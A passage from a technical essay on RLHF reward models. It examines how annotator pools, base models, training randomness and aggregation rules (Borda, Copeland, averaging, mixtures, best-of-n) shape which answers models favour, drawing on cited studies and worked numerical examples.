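The frank answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. It also has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for the warm answer and 2 for the vague one. But its Borda count is 60%, while the warm answer's is 65%, the average of 40% against the frank answer and 90% against the vague one. The reward model therefore ranks the warm answer first. The best-fitting scores put it about 0.15 points ahead of the frank answer, which implies that 54% of annotators would choose the warm answer over the frank one, when only 40% would. With a β of 10 and a starting policy that gives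 all three answers equally often, the trained policy would give the warm answer 81% of the time.

This is partly because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. The 60% who value the frank answer at 10 would have made the same choices if they had valued it at 4. Borda counts favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that stops mentioning grants for poor students because its users, who are mostly well-off, don't want to read about them. They also note that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

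The vague answer comes last, but how often it appears among the candidates can change which answer comes first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the result holds for any mix of candidate answers, as long as the Borda count is weighted by that mix. In the café case, the warm answer comes first only if vague answers make up more than a quarter of the candidates. Two suppliers could hire the same people and produce reward models with opposite rankings because one supplier's language model wrote vague answers more often. Near-duplicates can have the same effect, since a language model tends to produce many rewordings of one answer.

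Merging annotators' labels before training can also reverse a reward model's ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain that if a supplier passes on only the majority's choice for each pair, training follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The frank answer wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real networks score all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The proof does not show that this is common. For real reward models, the Borda count is best treated as a guide to which answers training tends to favour.

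The Borda order matches the order of average value under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer, independently of one another. Ordinary carelessness may come close to this. The café case does not, because opinions of the frank answer run from 0 to 10 while everyone values the vague answer at 2. Trade-off prompts are likely to look more like the café case.

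### Prompts that no annotator judged

Users ask about far more things than any annotator pool has judged, so a reward model mostly scores answers to prompts that were not in its data. How it ranks them depends on which features it happened to learn. Suppose that in every training pair the annotators chose an answer that was both franker and shorter. A reward model that gives 3 points for frankness and one that gives 3 points for brevity would both predict these choices with 95% probability. On a new prompt where the frank answer is long and the evasive one short, the first model would give the frank answer a 95% chance of winning and the second a 5% chance. The training data can't show which model is right, because both fit it equally well. Which feature a model learns can depend on the base model, random variation in training, or a coincidence in the dataset, such as the one between sustainability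 and irrelevance in Community Alignment.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well reward models carry over from one preference dataset to others meant to capture the same thing. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small reward model learned from each dataset's original labels, then labelled new pairs to train a larger one. One larger model, trained on HelpSteer3 with a method designed to improve transfer, beat its small teacher by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on another helpfulness dataset, but fell 2.61 points behind it on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Success on a model's own dataset was evidently a poor guide to its success elsewhere. The results don't show whether the model learned the wrong features or the annotators of the other dataset wanted something else.

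In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked more directly at what reward models learn from their data. They trained 25 reward models on PRISM and another 25 on the English part of Community Alignment. In each set of 25, 20 models were trained on a given user's choices and five were not. For each pair of answers, the researchers took the average probability that the 20 models gave to the user's actual choice and subtracted the average for the other five. A large difference means the 20 models got the pair right mostly by memorising it. The researchers then checked which features of the answers and users predicted these results.

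In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour certain language models' styles. They did badly on unseen pairs in which the user preferred an answer from a generally less popular language model. Users tended to rate the favoured language models more highly, so this shortcut works within PRISM, but it doesn't help with answers from language models outside the dataset.

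In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote all the answers, the users themselves mattered more. The reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, and treat the pattern as an artefact of recruitment. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the pattern may equally mean that these users wanted different answers, which made their preferences hard to predict from everyone else's.

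In both datasets, the reward models relied on simple cues for unseen pairs, favouring longer and more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. When users had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only by memorising it. For opinionated answers on political controversies in PRISM, the models predicted users' choices only moderately well, even after training on those choices, probably because the better answer depends on who is asking.

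Much of the models' memorisation also involved pairs where the user had a clear preference, instead of pairs where the preference was weak and memorisation might have helped. For PRISM, this may partly be because the training method required larger score gaps for clearer preferences. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment without that requirement.

These results probably overstate how much reward models memorise in normal use. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The models were also small, with 1 billion parameters, though a check with 3 billion gave similar results.

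Reward models trained on either dataset learned to favour length and compliance, which would make models from separate pools look more alike than their annotators are. Writers' styles and recruitment waves are specific to one dataset, so they would make the models disagree even if their annotators agreed.

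## How far apart are real reward models, and how much is due to the annotators?

Published reward models often rank the same answers differently. In a test on full-length answers, one model disagreed with two others on 31% and 40% of answer pairs. Nobody has shown how much of this disagreement comes from the annotators, because reward models trained on different annotators usually also differ in prompts, instructions, base model or training method. Studies that hold some of these fixed suggest that changing the base model can matter about as much as changing the data, and that chance alone produces a lot of disagreement. This evidence bears on the second condition, that reward models learn the differences between their annotators.

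### Scoring every one-word answer

Comparisons of reward models usually cover only the answers that somebody chose to test. Exhaustive token search instead scores every possible answer of a fixed length. Christian and colleagues applied it to ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public test and leaderboard for reward models. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Models built on Gemma, Google's open model family, have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

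The same developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" highest, and the Llama model scored "freedom" highest. They differed even more in what they scored lowest, which was mostly slurs and words about violence for the Gemma model and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama model.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" for the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data. Two reward models can therefore share a serious fault, which would appear as agreement in a comparison between them.

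All ten models' rankings of the tokens were positively correlated, but some were much more alike than others. Models with the same developer or base model tended to have more similar rankings. These correlations are hard to apply to real answers because most of the vocabulary consists of word fragments, code and punctuation, which few users will ever need to compare as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever.

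### Full-length answers

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between reward models on the kind of answers users read. They had the language model Qwen3 write ten answers to each of 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, which gives 45 answer pairs per prompt. Three published reward models ranked the answers: UltraRM and two Skywork models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

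| Rankings compared | Answer pairs ordered differently | Prompts with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork's Qwen model | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork's Llama model | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Two random rankings, for comparison | 50% | 10% |

If a system used best-of-n selection with these ten answers, replacing UltraRM with Skywork's Qwen model would change which answer the user receives for about 80% of prompts. Many of these changes may be unimportant, because a language model's ten answers to a prompt are often about equally good. The figures don't show whether any of the reversals involved values.

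Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different preference datasets used to train the models. But the models also differ in size and base model. UltraRM is built on an older Llama model, so its closer agreement with Skywork's Llama model could come from the shared model family.

### Opinions, and agreement with different groups

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people's answers to opinion questions. Each model scored every answer option for a question. Elle turned the scores into percentages by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and then compared these percentages with the shares of people who had chosen each option:

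alignment = average over questions of [1 − D(model's shares, people's shares) / D*]

D is a distance between the two sets of shares, and D* is its largest possible value. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the model Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B.

Despite this range, the models tended to match the same groups best. Elle also used OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle ranked the groups by their alignment scores with each model, and the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. All seven models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05).

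The range in alignment overstates how much the models disagree about which opinion is better. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of two options. A model that scores the options 0.4 and 0 gives the first a share of 60%, which is a perfect match. A model that scores them 4 and 0 gives it 98%, which is a poor match, though both models rank the first option higher. The alignment score therefore depends partly on how far apart a model's scores are.

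The shared ordering of groups may have a similar explanation. A model whose scores are all close together produces nearly equal shares, which will match whichever group is most evenly divided. The groups at the bottom of Elle's ranking included people who called themselves very liberal, who may be less divided on political questions. They also included Hindus and Buddhists, whose recorded shares are less reliable because American surveys include few of them. The seven models could therefore order the groups similarly without having learned similar values.

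In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with the spread of scores by using choices between answers instead. They took the ratings that PRISM participants had given to chatbot answers and checked how often each of nine reward models ordered a pair of answers as the participant had. For each of nine traits, such as age or religion, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Depending on the model, the gap was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender.

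These gaps don't necessarily mean that the reward models favour some groups' values. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each group's agreement was measured on different conversations. If members of one religion more often asked about subjects where the answers were nearly equal, any reward model would agree with them less. Comparing only the groups with the highest and lowest agreement also exaggerates differences when some groups are small. For one of the nine models, a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups could have arisen by chance (p = 0.22).

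### The base model

Li and colleagues conclude that preference data can change these gaps substantially even when the base model stays the same. Their example is RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, two reward models built on the same Mistral model. Their results also include the two models that gave their top scores to "LOVE" and "freedom". These models, called GRMs, had the same training data but different base models. Comparing the two pairs gives a rough idea of whether changing the preference data or the base model matters more.

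| Gap between groups, in percentage points | RM-Mistral | Eurus-RM | GRM built on Llama | GRM built on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Gender | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Employment | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Education | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Marital status | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| English proficiency | 11.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| Religion | 14.9 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
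| Ethnicity | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Location | 8.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On average, the gaps differ by 2.5 points between the two Mistral models and by 2.4 points between the two GRMs, so changing the base model affected the gaps about as much as changing the data. One pair of each kind is very little evidence, and the Mistral models came from different developers, who may have used different training methods. But the table shows that two reward models trained on identical judgements can differ in whom they agree with.

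Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, directly studied the influence of the base model. They focused on two groups of words that psychologists use to describe values. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the "greatest thing ever" question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

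They again used ten leading reward models. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect value and not just how familiar the words are. The differences were medium by the usual convention (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. Both families therefore put communion ahead of agency, but the Gemma models did so more strongly.

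The models also differed on other values. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results were less consistent when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse as expected, so the models may be responding to those words rather than to the values.

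To find the source of the difference between agency and communion, Christian and colleagues examined the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers, and Gemma to communion words. The difference appeared in both the original pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

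They confirmed this by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model. With β set to 1, rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn one language model (π₁) into another (π₂):

r(x, y) = log(π₂(y given x) / π₁(y given x)) + C(x)

This formula gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would produce. If one model gives a meaningless token a chance of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm of each ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that a token counts only if at least one model is likely to use it. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the target, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of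 Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size.

### Can preference data remove the base model's influence?

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. They used all of the roughly 77,000 comparisons in Skywork, and sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a much larger dataset that does not overlap with Skywork. They kept all other training settings identical. They saved each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each saved version.

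With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start. Training raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. For the finished models, the choice of dataset made little difference. Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 to remove most of it.

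Even that number was not enough in other cases. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained even with the largest amount of data. The two GRMs also differed strikingly, though their developers had used more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may preserve the base model's values too. If so, the base model matters more than usual for the two GRMs in the table of gaps between groups.

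Annotators may still matter a lot, because neither dataset represents a particular group of people. *RightDiff* (2026), which uses the Skywork data to train other reward models, reports that the data combines several sources covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, and was selected using both automatic rules and human checks. Unified Feedback also merges public datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. Mixing many sources tends to average out their differences, so two broad mixtures could have similar effects even if the groups of annotators within them would have had very different effects separately.

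The comparison of the datasets is also approximate. The researchers trained on 77,000 comparisons from Skywork but on no set of that size from Unified Feedback, so readers have to estimate the effect of the source by interpolating between the Unified Feedback results for 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. They plot only one finished model for each combination of base model and data, so readers can't tell how much the results would change with another random seed.

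Finally, the experiment tracked one pair of values on one question. Preference datasets consist mostly of requests for help and information, and probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so a reward model's answer to that question depends mostly on its base model. Labels probably have more effect when they address a value directly. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which kept the base model fixed, switching from harmlessness to helpfulness labels made the reward model far more likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks. The two experiments suggest that annotators have more influence on a value, relative to the base model, when their comparisons test it often.

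The earlier ten-model study can't show how much the base model matters in general. Christian and colleagues looked for features that predict how similarly two models rank the tokens. A regression with two features, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard and a shared base model, explained 80% of the variation, and closeness on the leaderboard accounted for most of that. But the models in second, third and fifth place were all built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and those in tenth, eleventh and twelfth place on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Rank, size and base model are so closely linked that a regression on so few models can't reliably separate their effects.

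If a developer trains a separate reward model on each of two suppliers' data, starting from different base models, the two reward models may rank answers differently even if the suppliers' annotators agree about everything.

### How much is chance?

Two reward models trained on the same data from the same base model can still differ, because training involves random choices such as the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples. This variation must be the baseline for any claim about the effect of annotators.

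Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report large differences between ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. They calculated the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer in four groups of RewardBench prompts. The average variance was above 4 in every group, so the scores typically had a standard deviation of about 2.

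This variance can greatly overstate disagreement, because it also counts the arbitrary constant that can be added to each model's scores for a prompt. Suppose three models score the frank answer and the warm answer about the café as follows.

| | Frank answer | Warm answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Third model | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The variance of the three models' scores for the frank answer is 12.3, yet all three predict the same 73% chance that an annotator would choose it.

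Banerjee and colleagues anticipated this objection and also calculated the variance of the difference between the scores for the preferred and rejected answers, where the constants cancel. They found that this variance was also substantial, so the models differed by more than constants. But this variance doesn't show how often the models would choose different answers. If three models gave differences of 1, 3 and 8, the variance would be 13, and all three would still choose the same answer.

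How often models disagree about a pair depends on how large the variation in their score differences is relative to the typical difference. Suppose the differences that many such models give for one pair follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the average difference is 4, only about 2% of the models reverse the order, and two models picked at random disagree about 4% of the time. If the average is 0.5, about 40% reverse it, and two models disagree 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Trade-off prompts often produce near ties, which random variation can easily reverse, so they are where chance and real differences in values are easiest to confuse.

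The ten models were also not fully independent. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model from a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. They then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten output layers. Each output layer has 2,048 parameters, and all ten use the same internal representation of an answer. Ten models trained completely separately could differ more. The study therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often chance changes a reward model's choice.

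Eisenstein and colleagues provide a better baseline, since they trained complete models and counted choices. Two models trained on the same comparisons but with different first-stage seeds picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. UltraRM and the Skywork models picked different winners from ten answers for 64% and 80% of prompts. These figures can't be meaningfully subtracted, because the tasks differ and 16 answers leave more room for disagreement than ten. Still, a considerable part of the disagreement between published reward models could remain even if they had all learned from the same people.

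### Why different datasets cannot isolate the annotators

Reward models trained on different preference datasets behave differently. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same base model, Pythia-1.4B, each on a different dataset: summaries, answers based on web searches, conversations with a volunteer-built assistant, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Training on one dataset tended to reduce accuracy on others. On harmlessness comparisons, the scores of the model trained for harmlessness shifted from the base model's in a different direction than those of the other four.

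The base model was the same, so it can't explain these results. But the annotators of the five datasets also did different tasks, such as comparing summaries or judging which answer was less harmful. Zeng and colleagues describe each reward model as the sum of a shared reward and a "drift" specific to its dataset. This drift combines the effects of the annotators, prompts, candidate answers and instructions, which the experiment doesn't separate.

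A larger dataset would not help. Suppose pool A judges answers to business questions and pool B judges answers to health questions, and the two record these choices:

| Share who choose the frank answer | Business questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 60% | No data |
| Pool B | No data | 40% |

The two pools may have different preferences, in which case pool A would choose the frank answer 60% of the time on health questions too. Or everyone may want more frankness about business than about health, in which case pool A would choose the frank answer to health questions 40% of the time. Both explanations fit the recorded choices exactly. A million more judgements of the same kind would make the 60% and the 40% more precise but would not fill the empty cells.

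The same difficulty arises if each supplier writes its own instructions. Statistical adjustment can help when the two sets of prompts overlap, because both pools have then judged similar questions. Without overlap, an adjustment relies entirely on assumptions about how each pool would have judged the prompts it did not see.

Public reward models also reflect annotators' values poorly on the questions where annotators differ most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with people's ratings of 500 items. For a large reward model built on Llama, the rank correlation was only 0.25 on all the items and 0.17 on the 375 about which people disagreed most. Some decline is inevitable, because an average rating is less reliable when people are divided. But when scores are only weakly related to people's ratings, the base model and chance can influence the ranking more.

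### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the possible causes by testing every combination of them. Two annotator pools would judge the same answer pairs, with half of each pool following one supplier's instructions and half the other's. Researchers would then train 40 reward models, using two base models for each of the four sets of labels and five random seeds per base model. That number is manageable, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained 50 small reward models for their study of memorisation.

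Comparing two models that differ only in their seed then shows the effect of chance in training. Comparing two that differ only in their base model, or only in their instructions, shows how much that factor adds. If the prompts cover several subjects, training on one subject at a time would also show how much the choice of prompts matters.

Even two random samples of annotators from the same pool would produce somewhat different labels. To control for this, researchers should also mix the two pools, divide the mixture at random into two groups of the original size, and train models on each group's labels. If the models trained on the real pools disagree more than the models trained on the random groups, the excess comes from differences between the pools.

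With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Models that differ in | Trade-off pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 15% |
| Random group of annotators, and seed | 18% |
| Annotator pool, and seed | 24% |
| Base model, and seed | 27% |

Here the annotator pool would account for about 6 of the 24 points, the difference between the third row and the second. Attributing all 24 points to the pool would overestimate its effect fourfold. The split is approximate because disagreement rates do not simply add. Two influences can push a ranking in opposite directions and cancel, and the pools may matter more with one base model than with another. Having every combination makes it possible to check for this.

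The test should report results for ordinary and trade-off prompts separately, since an overall average could hide a consistent reversal on the trade-offs. It should also record whether each reversal favours frankness or warmth, because reversals due to chance should favour each about equally often, while those due to the annotator pools should mostly favour one.

Some data for a smaller version already exist. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained reward models on public datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison, including about 8,000 comparisons from MultiPref and 20,000 from HelpSteer3. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, so researchers could train one reward model on each group's labels and compare the two with models trained on random groups. MultiPref is not ideal for this, because Findeis and colleagues found that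 its experts and non-experts want much the same style of answer. Ali and colleagues collected ratings from groups with clearer differences, such as liberals and conservatives, but used the ratings to tune policies directly, without training reward models.

Dataset size is another obstacle. In the experiments with Llama and Gemma, the base model's influence was still strong at 13,000 comparisons, so models trained on 8,000 might mostly reflect their base models. A small experiment could find no difference between two annotator pools because neither had supplied enough judgements to change the reward model much. Repeating it with increasing amounts of data would show whether a difference appears as the labels gain influence.

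## What happens to a system that uses the reward models interchangeably?

The effect depends on where the system swaps the reward models. If developers switch reward models at random while training one policy, the policy tends to learn an average of the models' values. If they train a separate policy with each reward model and divide requests among the policies, each answer reflects one model's values rather than the average. The same is true if they switch the reward model that picks the answer in best-of-n selection. Choosing the reward model by topic can give a single policy different values on different subjects. These differences matter for the third of the four conditions, that the system treats the models as interchangeable. The evidence is mostly mathematical. In the experiments that swapped reward models, researchers measured the quality of the answers, not the values they reflected.

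Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem they wrote, and the policy can give three answers. One reward model learned from annotators who value candour, and the other from annotators who value gentleness.

| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gentle | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The starting policy gives each answer equally often, β is 3, and each reward model does half of the scoring.

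### Swapping at random while one policy trains

At each training step the policy writes an answer y, the system picks reward model i with probability wᵢ, and that model's score becomes the reward. Because the pick doesn't depend on the answer, each answer earns its average score, Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y), over many steps. Training therefore maximises

average over the policy's answers of Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) − KL(π, π₀) / β

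This is the usual objective with the average score as the reward, so the best possible policy has the usual form:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(β · Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)) / Z(x)

The exponentials for the three answers are 20.1, 20.1 and 90.0, so the trained policy outputs the compromise answer 69% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time.

Swapping reward models at random may have a reasonable outcome, because it approximates a weighted sum of their scores while running only one model per answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a policy that serves several types of user should maximise their average reward. Different sets of scores can fit the data equally well, and they prove that only weighted sums of the types' scores are sure to rank answers the same way whichever set a developer has.

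Averaged values don't always produce a compromise, though. If both reward models scored the compromise 0.8, the averaged policy would give the candid and the gentle answer 39% of the time each, because their average scores are equal. The result also depends on the starting policy. With the original scores, if the starting policy gave the compromise only 5% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, training would raise the compromise to 19%, not 69%.

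The formula also requires the reward models to score on the same scale. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt has no effect, as before, but multiplying them does. If the second reward model's scores were all twice as large, the gentle answer would rise from 15% to 32% and the candid one would fall to under 2%. The second group of annotators would gain influence only because its model used a larger scale.

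Some training methods remove differences in scale by rescaling every batch, but this also changes the result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, scores a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the exponential formula then no longer holds. In groups of two, only which answer scored higher matters. The first reward model ranks the poem answers candid, compromise, gentle, and the second ranks them in reverse, so every answer beats every other half the time. The two models' effects cancel, and the policy stays at its starting probability of 33% for each answer. Larger groups preserve some information about the gaps between scores, but a reward model that scores the answers almost equally still has as much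 influence as one that scores them far apart. Vojnovic and Yun find that subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation, together with the standard KL penalty, restores the behaviour of ordinary RLHF.

The same loss of information occurs when the chosen reward model only labels which of two answers is better and the developers train the policy on the labels by direct preference optimisation. Shirali and colleagues show that such training follows the Borda count, as reward models trained on mixed annotators do, not the average score. One of their examples concerns summaries, and it works equally well with three reward models in place of their three types of user:

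| Summary | First model | Second model | Third model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With a β of 3, a policy trained on randomly swapped scores would give the medium summary 16% of the time. A policy trained on randomly swapped labels would give it 80% of the time, because two of the three models score it higher than the short summary and two score it higher than the long one. Swapping labels instead of scores made the compromise less common in the poem example but makes it far more common here, so developers can't assume that either method favours compromise.

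Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, finds the same split among policies that train on their own preferences while observing one another. In his example, one policy has a quarter of the influence and prefers an answer by 6 points, while two others share the rest and both prefer a different answer by 1 point. The first policy's answer wins if the size of each preference counts, and the other answer wins if all that counts is which answer each policy prefers.

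The result also depends on timing, because the derivation assumes that the reward models alternate quickly. If the developers trained with the first model until the policy settled and then did the same with the second, the policy would end up with the second model's values and give the gentle answer 82% of the time. This assumes that the KL penalty always refers to the original policy. If the penalty in the second stage instead referred to the policy that the first stage produced, the effects of the two stages would add up, and the policy would give the compromise 91% of the time.

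Two experiments included randomly switching between reward models as a baseline. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained a Llama model with four reward models, using one per batch of prompts to label pairs of answers. The reward models often disagreed. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the agreement score was 0.77 for one pair of reward models and 0.43 for another; random choices would give about 0.5. Average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning was as follows:

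| How the reward model was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model throughout, average of four runs | 73.6% |
| Average of all four models' scores | 73.7% |
| At random for each batch | 74.7% |
| The model ranked highest on RewardBench | 74.9% |
| By LASeR, a selector that learns during training | 76.3% |

Randomly swapping reward models worked about as well here as using the highest-ranked one alone, but worse on open-ended requests. On those requests, the policy trained with LASeR beat the one trained with randomly swapped reward models in 78% of comparisons, and the one trained with the highest-ranked model in 56%.

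Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, switched at random among four other reward models for each pair of answers. On all five of their benchmarks, the resulting policy scored 0.4 to 1.25 points below the average of the four policies trained with a single reward model each. The two experiments suggest that random switching does not ruin a policy but has no advantage either. Neither experiment tests the averaging formula, because the reward models supplied labels rather than scores.

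### One policy for each reward model

Suppose instead that the developers train one policy with each reward model and send each request to a policy at random. Users then meet a mixture of the policies:

chance of answer y = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y given x)

| Answer | First policy | Second policy | Mixture | Averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 82% | 0.2% | 41% | 15% |
| Gentle | 0.2% | 82% | 41% | 15% |
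| Compromise | 18% | 18% | 18% | 69% |

With the same reward models and weights as before, the compromise is now the least common answer instead of the most common. The mixture is the arithmetic mean of the two policies' probabilities, while the averaged policy is their geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each answer, rescaled so that the results sum to one. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, derive the geometric-mean identity for any number of policies and any weights, provided that each policy is optimal for its reward model and all share the same starting policy and penalty.

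A probability near zero pulls the geometric mean down much more than the arithmetic mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasts for the same event, 0.1% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%, but the geometric method gives about 3%. Similarly, a policy that almost never gives a certain answer can make that answer rare in the geometrically averaged policy, but not in the mixture.

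The mixture also does badly when scored by the reward models. Its answers average 1.09 across the two models, against 1.35 for the averaged policy and 1.17 for the untrained starting policy. By this measure, training two policies and splitting requests between them at random is worse than not training at all, because each policy's answers score 1.90 on its own reward model but only 0.28 on the other. The loss comes from the random assignment, since a user who always reached the policy trained on the preferences of people like them would do better than with the averaged policy.

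Developers who already have the separate policies can approximate the averaged policy without retraining by running them all at once and multiplying their probabilities for each next token. Kurennoy and colleagues show that this introduces an error, because policies that give similar probabilities for the next token can still differ on the tokens after it. In their two-token example, the shortcut gives one branch a probability of 62.5% when it should be 50%. They correct the error by generating several answers and choosing among them based on how much the policies' probabilities differed during generation. In small problems where they could calculate the error exactly, generating two answers instead of one removed 70% to 95% of the error.

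A system with several policies may assign requests by a rule instead of at random. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a router that predicts, from the prompt alone, how highly each language model's answer would score, and sends the prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. If the first reward model supplied those scores, the poem would always go to the first policy. If each policy's own reward model supplied them, the policies would tie at 1.90, and the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores would determine which policy answered.

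### Best-of-n selection with a changing scorer

Best-of-n selection involves no training that could average out the reward models' differences. Say the starting policy writes ten answers about the poem, and the system picks one of the two reward models at random to score them all. The first model scores a candid answer highest whenever there is one, and the second does the same for a gentle answer. The user gets the compromise 2% of the time, compared with 98% if the system averaged the two models' scores before choosing. Generating more answers makes the compromise rarer. With three answers, the user would get it 26% of the time.

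If the system sends each answer to whichever reward model is free, different models may score answers to the same prompt, and the arbitrary constants in their scores can then decide which answer wins. For example, if the second model's constant were 5 points higher and the answers' scores otherwise differed by less than 5 points, the winner would always be an answer scored by the second model.

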